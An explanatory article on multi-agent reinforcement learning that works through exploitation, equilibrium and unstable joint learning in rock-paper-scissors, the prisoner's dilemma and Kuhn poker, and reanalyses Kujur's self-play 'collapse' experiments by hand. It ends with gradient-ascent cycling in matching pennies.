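# Exploiting predictable opponents and instability in multi-agent learning

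## Background: best responses, equilibrium and unstable learning

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with two or more agents that act in a shared environment and change their behaviour as they gain experience. The agents are usually programs, though much of the theory applies equally to people and firms. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent that meets a fixed or predictable opponent usually learns to exploit the opponent's habits, sometimes greatly lowering the opponent's score. The falling score alone does not show whether the opponent is being exploited or learning has broken down, as can happen when agents that learn together keep adjusting to one another's policies without settling. The two cases need different remedies, and game theory supplies most of the vocabulary for telling them apart.

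### Games and best responses

A game consists of players, the actions available to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A policy, usually called a strategy in game theory, specifies an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it can face. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

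Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Take an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. The possible replies earn, on average per round:

- rock: 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- paper: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25
- scissors: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

Paper is the best response, meaning the policy that earns the most against the other players' given policies. A mixture of moves cannot earn more, because it earns a weighted average of the three moves' payoffs.

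A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. A player who does this averages 0 whatever the opponent does. The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the average payoff a player can guarantee, which is 0 here but can differ from zero if the rules favour one side. A policy's exploitability is how far its average payoff falls below the value of the game against a best response. The rock-heavy opponent has an exploitability of 0.25. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who notices can play scissors every round. One such loss cancels the average gain from four rounds of playing paper against the rock-heavy opponent. Playing equal thirds avoids this risk but gains nothing on average, and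 designers of poker programs have had to decide how much of that safety to give up for higher winnings.

Many games are not zero-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives it these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
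| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the choice that earns the most given what the partner does. If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5. If the partner defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting is therefore the best response in a single round whatever the partner does, so a player doesn't need to predict the partner's choice. The same holds for the partner, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player earns 1, although they would each earn 3 if both cooperated. When the same two players meet again, a partner can punish defection in a later round, so always defecting may no longer be the best policy.

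### Exploitation, instability and harm to the group

Exploitation means earning more than equilibrium play would by responding to a particular opponent's weaknesses or habits. It requires only one learner. Joint learning is unstable when policies keep changing, or small deviations grow, because each agent reacts to the others' changes. This requires at least two adapting agents. Neither definition determines whether the group as a whole ends up worse off, and the small games above show that exploitation, instability and group losses don't always occur together.

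| Situation | Exploitation | Instability | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learner plays paper against the fixed, rock-heavy opponent | yes | no | no |
| Two learners in rock-paper-scissors each chase the other's latest favourite move | by turns | yes | no |
| Two players settle on mutual defection | no | no | yes: 2 points in total instead of 6 |
| One player defects against a partner who always cooperates | yes | no | yes: 5 points in total instead of 6 |

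A zero-sum game can never show a loss to the group, because the players' payoffs always sum to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is stable because each player is making the best response to the other, but both would earn more if both cooperated. In the last row, the defector earns 5, compared with 1 at equilibrium. This is not clearly exploitation, because defection is the best response to any partner and required no knowledge of this one. Judging the group's outcome by the players' combined points also assumes that a point is worth the same to both.

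### Why a learning opponent makes the target move

The theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, is firmest for a single agent in a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another, and fixed rewards. A fixed opponent fits this model because its choices, even random ones, follow fixed probabilities, as dice rolls do. Against the rock-heavy player, rock-paper-scissors becomes a slot machine with three arms that pay 0, 0.25 and −0.25 on average. After 400 tries of each arm, the observed averages would typically lie within about 0.04 of the true ones, which is close enough for any competent single-agent method to pick paper with some confidence.

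Garrido-Merchán points out that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct as long as their behavior stays fixed, but fails when they are learning. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this failure does no visible harm because defection is the better choice whatever the partner does. The stag hunt is more typical. Two hunters who go for the stag together earn 4 each, a hunter who goes for it alone earns 1, and hunting hare earns 3 regardless. Stag is the better choice if the partner hunts stag (4 against 3), and hare is better if the partner hunts hare (3 against 1), so the best choice can change when the partner's choice does.

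Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, treat a moving target as the feature that distinguishes multi-agent from single-agent learning. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors, where one agent leans towards paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first reacts to that, and so on. They add that many programs train on a stored memory of past rounds, which no longer reflects how the opponent plays if the opponent has changed since then.

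*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports trials by Hu and Wellman that show this effect in a small grid game with unique equilibrium values. When each agent ignored the other and ran Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that estimates the value of each action, play converged in 20% of trials. Nash-Q converged in every trial, but it needs much more information, because each agent must see the others' rewards and keep estimates for all joint actions.

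Adaptation by others also limits how long exploitation lasts. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls this "self-undermining" because the harder an agent exploits a regularity in other people's behaviour, the sooner they have reason to change, and the regularity disappears. The argument depends on the others being able to adapt, since a program whose policy nobody updates will keep losing in the same way.

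In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents keep learning too. This method has been used to build superhuman programs for Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy (*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, 2025). Its classical guarantee applies when both players of a two-player zero-sum game use no-regret rules, meaning rules whose average shortfall against the best single action in hindsight shrinks to zero. The average of all the policies they have used then approaches an equilibrium, but the policy in use at any given moment may not. For example, a player who cycles forever through equal stretches of rock, paper and scissors plays each action a third of the time over whole cycles. That average policy has an exploitability of 0, while the policy at any moment has an exploitability of 1. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*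 (2026) therefore examines the exploitability of the individual policies as well as the average. On benchmark games, the latest policies can approach equilibrium substantially faster than the average does.

### Two demands on a learner

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, found that some earlier algorithms converged to a policy that might not be optimal against the actual opponent, while others might not converge at all. They required a learner to do two things. If the other players settle on stationary policies, which draw actions from the same distribution every round, the learner must arrive at a best response to them. The learner must also converge, at least in self-play. They limited this second requirement to self-play because no algorithm can guarantee convergence against every opponent and still always find best responses.

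By this standard, a learner must exploit a fixed opponent. A program that never learned to win the 0.25 a round available against the rock-heavy player would fail.

Bowling and Veloso's own method, "Win or Learn Fast", has the learner change its policy slowly while it is winning and quickly while it is losing. They proved that it meets both demands in games with two players and two actions each. The proof also assumed that each player could see the other's probabilities of choosing each action, rather than just the moves, and that the players learned in infinitely small steps. Conitzer and Sandholm removed all four restrictions in *AWESOME* (2003), which stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium".

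1. Before play begins, it computes one Nash equilibrium and starts by playing its own part in it.
2. It divides play into epochs. After each epoch it compares how often every player, itself included, used each action with the equilibrium probabilities. While the differences stay within a tolerance, it carries on.
3. If a difference is too large, it picks an action at random and plays only that. After later epochs it switches whenever another action would have done clearly better against the frequencies it has just seen.
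4. During this phase it also compares each player's frequencies with those of the epoch before. If they have shifted too far, somebody is still changing, so it forgets everything and restarts from the equilibrium.

Conitzer and Sandholm's proof depends on lengthening the epochs and shrinking the tolerances over time. If both stayed constant, chance would eventually make a steady player look unsteady, and the algorithm would keep restarting forever. If A is the total number of actions summed over all players, N the length of an epoch and ε its tolerance, their condition is essentially that the product of 1 − A/(Nε²) over all epochs stays above zero. Each restart then has some chance of being the last, and because the algorithm can restart any number of times, it converges with probability 1.

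Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) tested AWESOME at rock-paper-scissors against a player who chose rock 40% of the time, paper 60% and scissors never. The best response is paper, which cannot lose to this player, whereas scissors beats the most common move but loses to rock. AWESOME began by playing each move a third of the time, then rejected the equilibrium hypothesis after a while and switched to the best response. Fictitious play, an old method that always plays the best response to the opponent's whole past record, got there sooner. In self-play, AWESOME never left the equilibrium it had computed at the outset, so it met the convergence requirement with little learning.

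The guarantee also requires that the players know the payoffs, can compute an equilibrium, and all compute the same one, and that the game is a single situation played repeatedly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that no single algorithm meets both demands in general games. This is compatible with the guarantee if "general" includes games with many states and unknown payoffs, which AWESOME does not handle.

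Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, object to the demands themselves because they constrain how an agent plays and ignore the payoff it gets. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, averages 3 a round against itself in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1 for the single-round equilibrium. Powers and Shoham propose instead that an agent should get close to the best-response payoff against a chosen class of opponents, get a good payoff in self-play, and never get much less than the safe minimum against any opponent. Conitzer and Sandholm concede that equilibria of the repeated game can give higher payoffs, but argue that these equilibria depend on how much the players care about the future, and that this dependence makes little sense when a program repeats a game only for practice.

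They also answer the objection that stationary opponents are irrational and so should not occur. People write programs by hand and leave them unchanged, a defective agent may be unable to change, and some agents accept a result that is good enough.

### Four checks

Problems often appear after a perturbation, a change imposed from outside such as a removed action, a forced move, an error or a new participant. If a measured quantity then falls by a large amount, we call the fall a collapse, whatever its cause. Four checks help identify the cause.

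Freezing one side means stopping one agent's learning while the other continues. If the damage persists, mutual adaptation cannot be what sustains it. The rock-heavy player, for example, keeps losing 0.25 a round to paper because its strategy doesn't change. If two learners are chasing each other, freezing either one ends the chase. The size of the loss in this test can mislead, however, because a learner frozen mid-cycle may be playing pure rock and will then lose far more to a best response than if it had kept learning.

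When the perturbation alters the rules, losses should be measured against the equilibrium of the changed game, which has to be computed afresh. Suppose one player of rock-paper-scissors may no longer play scissors. That player's best policy is now to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, and the value of the game to that player drops from 0 to −1/3. The restricted player therefore loses an average of a third of a point a round even when both sides play perfectly. If the restricted player instead plays rock and paper equally often, an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of half a point a round, of which only the extra sixth of a point is due to exploitation.

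Players' policies are a better guide than their scores to whether behaviour has settled. Two players who keep switching moves to beat each other at rock-paper-scissors can both average about 0, as they would at equilibrium, and Garrido-Merchán warns that a flat learning curve in games of this kind may hide a cycle. Moves can also keep changing when the policies are stable. In Powers and Shoham's version of chicken, two players can follow a fixed rule of taking turns to dare and yield, which makes their moves alternate forever and earns them an average of 2.5 each, compared with 2 each if both always yield.

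The last check is to undo the perturbation. If the earlier behaviour returns, the collapse was a response to the changed conditions; if it doesn't, the agents may have moved to a different equilibrium. For example, if one of two stag hunters is forced to hunt hare for long enough, the partner will respond correctly by switching to hare too. When the restriction is lifted, neither hunter has a reason to be the only one to return to stag, so both keep earning 3 instead of the 4 they earned before.

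## A poker player that loses the right to bet

A rock-paper-scissors player who can't play scissors loses an average of a third of a point per round, even if both sides play perfectly. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tried something similar on programs learning Kuhn poker, a betting game with three cards. Halfway through training, the first player lost the right to bet. Its average result fell from roughly the equilibrium value to a loss of 0.926 units a hand, nearly its whole stake of 1. Kujur attributes this collapse to "co-adaptation", in which two learners react to each other's changes. The game is small enough to check that explanation by hand, and nearly all the numbers fit a simpler one, that the second player learned the best response to an opponent who could only check and fold.

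### Rules and equilibria

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn reduced poker to a game simple enough to solve completely. Each player puts 1 unit into the pot and draws one card from a pack of three: a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets 1 more unit. After a check, the second player can also check or bet. A player facing a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the original unit. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins 1 unit from the other if there was no bet, or 2 units if a bet was called.

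The game has only two actions, betting and passing. Calling counts as betting and folding counts as passing, so a player who is not allowed to bet cannot call either.

At equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a unit (0.056) per hand. The second player's only equilibrium policy is to bet or call with every king, bluff with a third of jacks after a check, call a bet with a third of queens, and otherwise pass.

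The first player has a family of equilibrium policies. Let γ be the probability that the first player opens with a bet when holding a king, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The first player must then open with a bet with probability γ/3 when holding a jack, and never when holding a queen. When facing a bet, the first player always calls with a king, calls with a queen with probability (1 + γ)/3, and always folds a jack.

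These fractions leave the other player with nothing to gain by changing strategy. Suppose the first player holds a queen, checks and faces a bet, and the second player bets every king and a fraction b of jacks. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, for an average of (2b − 2)/(1 + b), which equals the loss from folding when b is 1/3. The first player would gain by always calling with a queen if the second player bluffed more often than that, and by always folding it if the second player bluffed less often.

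At γ = 0 the first player never opens with a bet. This member of the family matters for the experiment, and its results against the second player's equilibrium policy are easy to list:

| First player's card | Second player's card | Play after the first player checks | First player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Check | −1 |
| Jack | King | Bet, fold | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Bet a third of the time; the queen then calls a third of the time | +2/3 |
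| Queen | King | Bet; the queen calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | Bet a third of the time; the king calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | Check | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely and add up to −1/3, so the average is −1/18.

Kuhn poker remains a standard test because researchers can compute exactly how exploitable a strategy is. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) reports an average exploitability of 0.4583 across the two seats for a player who chooses every action at random. A player who always checks and folds does much worse, losing 1 chip a hand to a best response.

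### The experiment

Most of Kujur's runs used tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value in a table and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It picked at random in 15% of decisions so that it kept trying the alternatives. One program played both seats, with separate table entries for each. Using a separate program for each seat made no noticeable difference.

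The main experiments had 20 runs of 20,000 hands, each with a different random seed. Some control experiments had five runs. After 10,000 hands, the rules changed for the first player. In one version, that player could no longer bet or call, so it had to check and then fold to any bet. In the other, it lost only the opening bet and could still call or fold.

| Condition | Seeds | First player's average per hand |
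|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | −0.034 |
| Opening bet removed | 20 | −0.065 |
| All bets removed, learning continues | 20 | −0.926 |
| All bets removed, learning frozen at the change | 5 | −0.141 |
| All bets removed, static equilibrium opponent | 5 | −0.228 |
| All bets removed, then restored | 5 | −0.025 |

The timing of the change hardly mattered. Removing bets after 3,000, 10,000 or 17,000 hands gave losses between 0.925 and 0.927. Kujur also reports that the collapse took four episodes on average, and that recovery was as quick once bets were restored. If an episode is one hand, four are too few to learn a complete policy, because the second player will probably not have been dealt all three cards by then. The figure may instead be how long the reward took to start changing.

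### The same numbers by hand

Kujur calculates that, in the worst case, a second player who always bets wins 1 from a player who must check and fold. We did the rest of the arithmetic in this section ourselves, using only the rules and the rate of random exploration.

Suppose that after a check the second player bets a fraction j of jacks and a fraction q of queens. A jack wins 1 by betting, because the first player must fold, and loses 1 by checking, because the other card is always higher. A queen wins 1 by betting and breaks even on average by checking. A king wins 1 either way. The first player's average is therefore

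−(2j + q)/3.

The second player's best response is to bet every jack and queen, which gives −1. A Q-learner that explores 15% of the time cannot quite do this. With two actions available, half of its random choices are also bets, so it bets 92.5% of the time. The formula then gives −0.925, against a measured −0.926. The other exploration rates fit as well:

| Random exploration | Share of hands bet | Calculated result | Measured result |
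|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | −0.975 | −0.974 to −0.976 |
| 15% | 92.5% | −0.925 | −0.924 to −0.927 |
| 30% | 85% | −0.850 | −0.849 to −0.853 |

The measured ranges cover three learning rates, which barely affected the result. Kujur also ran a DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and gradually lowered its exploration rate to 1%. For that final rate, the formula gives −0.995, and the measured result was −0.994. The lower exploration rate is enough to explain why the network lost more than the table, which the paper presents as a more severe collapse. With exploration held at 15%, the network's result was −0.923.

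Against the static equilibrium opponent, j is 1/3 and q is 0, so the first player should lose 2/9, or 0.222. The measured loss was 0.228. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), a paper on learning to exploit weak poker players, gives the same figures from an exact calculation. Against a player who always folds, its equilibrium player wins 0.2222 from the second seat, while a best response wins 1.000.

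The frozen learner's result of −0.141 implies that 2j + q was about 0.42, whereas a best response would make it 3. The second player had therefore stopped learning while it still rarely bet a jack or a queen, a sensible policy against an opponent who can call.

Removing only the opening bet should leave the first player's equilibrium value at −1/18, because the player can still use the policy with γ = 0, which never opens with a bet. The measured value of −0.065 is close to this.

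In each of these cases, the result should be the payoff of the changed game against whatever the second player can learn. If the second player keeps learning, it reaches the best response, apart from its built-in random moves. The first player has no other policy available, so the pair is then at an equilibrium of the changed game.

### Co-adaptation with only one player adapting

*A Minimal Decision Capacity Threshold Prevents Catastrophic Exploitation in Self-Play RL*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports a five-seed version of the experiment and calls the result a "structural instability in learning dynamics". The full paper describes a "deterministic exploitation attractor", a fixed point that learning approaches and then stays at, and reports a reward variance of only 5 × 10⁻⁶ after the collapse. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. "Attractor" fits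 better than "instability", because the first player's policy cannot change and the second player's policy settles.

Kujur's third proposition supports the fixed-point description. It states that when the first player has no choices left, the second player's estimates converge to those of the best response, and the resulting pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium of the reduced game. The reasoning is the same as that given earlier for any fixed opponent. The proof assumes a learning rate that shrinks over time, but the close match in the table above suggests that a constant rate worked well enough in a game this small.

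"Co-adaptation" doesn't fit well either. Both controls, the frozen learner and the static equilibrium opponent, stop the second player from learning, so they show that the large loss requires the second player to adapt. Showing that the first player's adaptation also matters would require freezing the first player alone. The rule change has already done that, because even if the first player keeps updating its table, the entries no longer affect what it does.

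Kujur takes the gap between −0.228 and −0.926 as a measure of co-adaptation. The gap measures how much the second player gains by replacing its old equilibrium policy with a best response. This gain is exactly 7/9 of a unit before exploration reduces it.

A companion paper, *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), further weakens the case for mutual reaction. Kujur trained an adversary to choose which actions the first player would lose. The first player's average result was −0.975 ± 0.09 in self-play and −0.841 ± 0.36 against a frozen opponent. Kujur concludes that self-play amplifies the damage, but the two ranges overlap heavily. Losses were also large when the opponent did not learn, because the adversary could fit the removals to the opponent's existing policy.

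Whether the original case counts as exploitation depends on which game is used for comparison. The second player takes advantage of a completely predictable opponent to earn far more than the old game's equilibrium payoff of 1/18, but it earns no more than the equilibrium payoff of the changed game, where the first player cannot make mistakes because its every move is forced. The comparison with the changed game is the better guide to a remedy, since better training cannot help a player with no choices. Kujur found that rewarding the program for varied play made no difference, while restoring the missing actions did help. That recovery is also evidence against lasting damage to what the program had learned, though Kujur cautions that recovery may be less reliable in deeper neural networks.

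Kujur answers part of this, accepting that a player without choices reduces the game to a best-response problem but saying that the paper's contribution is the abrupt transition seen in learning. Q-learning lost 0.926 with no choices left and 0.065 with one type of choice left, and restoring the other type gained only 0.03 more. This is a fair empirical point. Simple learners often fail to converge in self-play, as Hu and Wellman's grid-game trials showed, so nobody could assume that these would land so close to the calculated values. But the paper goes further and explains the transition by the number of choices the player retains.

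### Counting the remaining choices

Kujur's measure is contingent action capacity, or CAC. It counts the information sets in which the player still has at least two legal actions. An information set is a situation as the player sees it, here the player's own card and the betting so far. A weighted version, CAC_w, multiplies each such information set by its reach, the probability that play gets there:

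CAC_w = sum of reach(h) over every information set h with two or more legal actions.

The weighted values in the experiment were 0 with all bets removed, 0.473 with only the opening bet removed and 1.473 with none removed. The 0.473 is how often the first player checked and then faced a bet. The paper gives unweighted counts of 0, 1 and 2, treating all three cards as one situation. Counting information sets by the stated definition would give 0, 3 and 6.

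Two further propositions link the measure to the loss. The first states that at a capacity of zero, the first player's value is minus whatever a best response earns against its only policy. The best response needs no randomness, and a program can find it by working backwards from the ends of the game. The second proposition concerns a single retained choice with reach ρ. If v* is the player's value from that point on and v_f the value with forced moves, the player's overall value is at least

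ρ × v* + (1 − ρ) × v_f.

The improvement over having no choices is thus ρ × (v* − v_f). Kujur concludes from this that retaining a single choice with positive reach prevents collapse, and that higher reach gives stronger protection. The proof's example treats the choice between calling and folding as certain to arise, although the measured reach was 0.473. The second player can also change the reach by betting more or less often.

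Kuhn poker provides counterexamples to both conclusions. The table below gives the first player's value when it keeps different sets of choices and must check or fold everywhere else. The reach figures assume best play and that the second player bets whenever betting and checking are equally good.

| Choices the first player keeps | Information sets with a choice | Total reach | Value to the first player |
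|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Call or fold, with a jack only | 1 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Call or fold, with a queen only | 1 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| Call or fold, with a king only | 1 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Opening bet, with any card | 3 | 1 | −1/9 |
| Call or fold, with any card | 3 | 4/9 | −1/18 |

A choice between calling and folding that arises only with a jack is worthless, even if the player reaches it with positive probability, because calling with the lowest card loses 2 units and folding loses 1. With a queen, calling breaks even on average against a second player who bets every hand. Calling instead of folding therefore saves the player 1 unit in the third of hands where they hold a queen.

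The choice with a king arises half as often but is worth far more. Calling with a king wins 2, and the threat of a call also stops the second player from betting with a queen. The second player still bluffs with a jack, because checking with a jack always loses. Across the six possible deals, the first player then loses 1 four times, wins 1 once and wins 2 once, for an average of −1/6.

If the first player can open with a bet but must fold to any bet, the game's value to that player is −1/9. The second player can now win 1 after every check by betting, so the first player opens with a bet on every king, every queen and a third of jacks. The second player calls with every king and a third of queens. On average, the first player then wins 7/6 with a king, loses 1/2 with a queen and loses 1 with a jack. This player has a choice in every hand but does worse than one who can only choose whether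 to call or fold, a decision that arises in fewer than half of hands.

The transition may have looked so abrupt because Kujur's sweep went directly from no choices to a restriction that does not lower the player's equilibrium value. Testing the queen's choice alone, or the king's, would have given values between −1 and −1/18.

The loss can vary even when capacity is zero. At full strength, the adversary in the companion paper learned to make the first player check and call with a jack, bet with a queen, and check and fold with a king. Every move is still forced, but a best response now wins an average of 7/6 a hand, or about 1.04 with 15% exploration. The measured loss was 0.98 ± 0.07.

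Kujur's companion paper concedes that the weighted count does not fully measure the damage. When the adversary could restrict three information sets, it did slightly more harm than random removals (−0.25 against −0.21) but left the player with more weighted capacity (0.68 against 0.37). The paper proposes another version, CAC_v, which also weights each choice by how much the player would lose by taking the forced action instead of the best one. This handles the jack correctly, because the forced fold is already the best action, but the correlation with the player's reward rises only from 0.77 to 0.81. CAC_v still adds up the choices separately, so it misses effects like the king's, where a possible call changes how the opponent plays other hands. In a game small enough to solve, computing the value of the changed game accounts for all such effects.

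### Other games

The same result appears in its simplest form in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who can no longer choose heads always shows tails. An opponent that explores at random 15% of the time then wins 92.5% of rounds, which gives the player an expected average payoff of −0.85. The measured average was −0.851.

Leduc poker is larger, with six cards, two rounds of betting and separate actions for folding, checking or calling, and raising. A player who can't raise can still choose between folding and calling, so its capacity stays above zero. Its average payoff still fell to −0.252, compared with an equilibrium value of about −0.087 in the full game. Kujur lists this as a collapse, which seems to conflict with the claim that keeping one choice prevents collapses.

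In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the first player lost the ability to cooperate and ended with an average of +1.12. Its payoff did not collapse, because always defecting is already an equilibrium policy. Kujur therefore applies the threshold only to changes that force a player into bad moves an opponent can exploit. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the measure depend on payoffs again, when it was supposed to work by counting choices.

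Liar's Dice raises a similar problem. Two players each roll a die in secret, then take turns making ever higher claims about both dice, such as "at least one 4", until someone challenges. When Kujur removed all of the first player's claims and left only the challenge, that player's average was −0.032 and there was no collapse. Kujur attributes this to the player still being able to choose when to challenge. But if a challenge is the only legal action, the player has no such choice, and the capacity is zero by definition. Another possible explanation is that challenging is often a good move in this game, so being forced to do it does little harm.

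In another version the first player always had to take the lowest legal action, and the average fell to −0.524. If the claims run from one 1 up to one 6, then from two 1s up to two 6s, and the forced player always makes the next claim up, the second player can win every time, so the value of the changed game is −1. After the opening claim of one 1, the second player can claim two 1s, which forces a claim of two 2s. That claim is false unless the second player holds a 2, so a challenge wins. A second player who does hold a 2 can claim two 2s instead and force a false claim of two 3s. Exploration explains some of the gap between −0.524 and −1, but the second player had probably not finished learning. With 24,576 information sets in the game, a learner may need many more hands to reach −1.

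Kujur also tried a coordination game in which two players score a point when both match a target with one of three actions. Restricting one player to a single action reduced the average score from 1.57 to 1.44. A mild loss makes sense because a partner in a cooperative game has no reason to exploit the restriction. But the test may be weak. If the scores are totals over the ten rounds of an episode, random play would earn about 1.1, so the players had learned little that the restriction could undo.

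### Policy-gradient learners and opponent populations

REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of estimating the actions' values, both ended at −0.500 in Kuhn poker rather than losing 0.926. Kujur attributes this to their use of softmax, a formula that turns numerical preferences into probabilities that are never exactly zero. Softmax also lets the probability of betting come as close to 1 as the preferences allow.

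The formula above suggests that the second player may instead have been choosing at random, having learned little or nothing. An opponent who bets half of jacks and half of queens wins exactly 0.5 from a player who checks and folds. Other mixtures give the same result, such as betting three quarters of jacks and no queens, so settling the question would require the betting frequencies. Kujur's companion paper provides some evidence that softmax is not the cause. In that paper, the same kind of PPO program averaged −0.85 in Kuhn poker under the adversary's removals. A player held to even the most harmful set of forced moves loses only 2/3 a hand to an opponent who plays at random, so the second player there must have learned to do better than chance.

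Kujur also tested whether a varied population of opponents would protect the restricted player. The method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), comes from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. It works in rounds:

1. Each player starts with a population of one policy, which acts at random.
2. The program plays the policies in the populations against one another and records the average payoffs in a table.
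3. It treats this table as a small game in which a move consists of choosing a policy, and calculates a mixture of policies for each player.
4. For each player it trains a new policy, as close as possible to a best response to the other players' mixtures, and adds it to that player's population. It then returns to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with "always rock" first gains "always paper". Paper wins the small game between those two, so the next addition is "always scissors". With all three in the population, the equilibrium mixture is a third of each. Responding only to the newest policy would repeat the same sequence forever. A two-player version of the method that uses an equilibrium of the small game in step 3 is known as double oracle. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that PSRO converges to a Nash equilibrium if both the mixtures and the best responses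 are exact. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact best responses so that any difference in performance must come from how the mixtures are calculated.

Lanctot and colleagues wanted policies that work with more than one partner or opponent. In a laser-tag game, programs that had learned together lost 34% to 72% of their reward when paired with programs from a separate but otherwise identical training run. A parallel approximation of PSRO reduced the loss to between 5% and 15%. In Leduc poker, population training earned more against fixed opponents than neural fictitious self-play, a method that combines best-response learning with an average of past policies, but it ended up further from equilibrium. Training against a mixture thus produced policies that exploited weak play better but were easier to exploit themselves.

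For Kuhn poker without bets, the equilibrium payoff is −1, so a population method that works well should bring the first player close to losing everything. Kujur's text says that the first player's result improves steadily as the population grows. The reported averages go the other way:

| Opponent population | First player's average |
|---|---|
| 3 policies | −0.275 |
| 5 policies | −0.418 |
| 15 policies | −0.598 |

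The five-policy figure comes from only three seeds, but its direction would be expected if the second player's mixture moves closer to a best response as the population grows. The small populations seem to have protected the first player because they still contained many weak opponents, as freezing the second player's learning did.

### A reward close to equilibrium

Kujur claims that a player who loses only the right to make the opening bet stabilises near the Nash equilibrium, based on an average reward of −0.065, close to the equilibrium value of −1/18. But at equilibrium the second player bluffs with a third of jacks, and a Q-learner with 15% exploration can bet a jack only 7.5% or 92.5% of the time at any given moment, unless its two estimates tie. It could match the equilibrium frequency on average by switching between these rates, but that would be a cycle, which Garrido-Merchán warned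 can occur even when the learning curve is flat.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that some value-based algorithms cannot represent a policy that mixes actions, and so cannot reach low exploitability in many games. They compared algorithms over 7,000 training runs in five larger games, and neither PSRO nor neural fictitious self-play outperformed carefully tuned policy-gradient methods such as PPO. This is another reason to suspect that PPO's −0.500 in Kuhn poker is due to how Kujur set it up.

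In Leduc poker, the Q-learner's rewards did not show how weak its policy was. They looked unremarkable before any action was removed, but its exploitability was already 1.63. Reddi and colleagues report 2.37 for completely random play in the same game. Two copies of a weak policy can earn roughly the equilibrium payoff against each other because neither takes advantage of the other's mistakes. After raises were removed, exploitability rose to 1.93, a modest increase for a player that was already easy to beat. In Kuhn poker, Kujur reports that exploitability was heading towards zero before the change. Measuring it again after the loss of the opening bet, and recording how often each side bluffed and called, would show whether the policies had settled or were still changing in response to each other.

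## Two adapting players who never settle

In Kujur's poker experiment, only one side could respond to the other, so play settled. When both players respond, they can keep changing their strategies indefinitely, and matching pennies is the simplest game in which this happens. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the first player shows heads with probability 1/2 + x and the second with probability 1/2 + y, the first earns an average of 4xy a round and the second earns −4xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where each player is equally likely to show heads or tails.

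### Circling in matching pennies

Let each player repeatedly shift its probability in the direction that would raise its own payoff. This method is gradient ascent. The first player gains 4y for each unit it adds to x, and the second loses 4x for each unit it adds to y. If both take a step of size h at the same moment, the new values are

x′ = x + 4hy and y′ = y − 4hx.

Squaring and adding them gives

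x′² + y′² = (1 + 16h²)(x² + y²).

Every step therefore takes the pair further from equilibrium. With h = 0.05, the squared distance grows by 4% a step, so the distance doubles in about 35 steps, slightly more than the 32 steps needed to complete a circle. Suppose the first player starts by showing heads 60% of the time (x = 0.1) and the second starts at even odds. The second player drifts towards tails, the first follows to get matches, the second moves back towards heads, and so on. After 82 steps, the distance has grown from 0.1 to 0.5. The probabilities soon reach their limits of 0 and 1, and the players keep circling near the edges.

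Smaller steps slow the growth without stopping it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the distance stays constant and the players trace a circle. Taking turns also prevents the growth, because x² + y² + 4hxy stays the same after each pair of moves, but the players keep circling.

If the first player instead stays at 60% heads, y falls by 0.02 every step, reaches −0.5 after 25 steps and stays there. The second player then always shows tails and wins 0.2 a round on average, which is ordinary exploitation of a fixed opponent.

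### Cycles, chaos and drift to the edge

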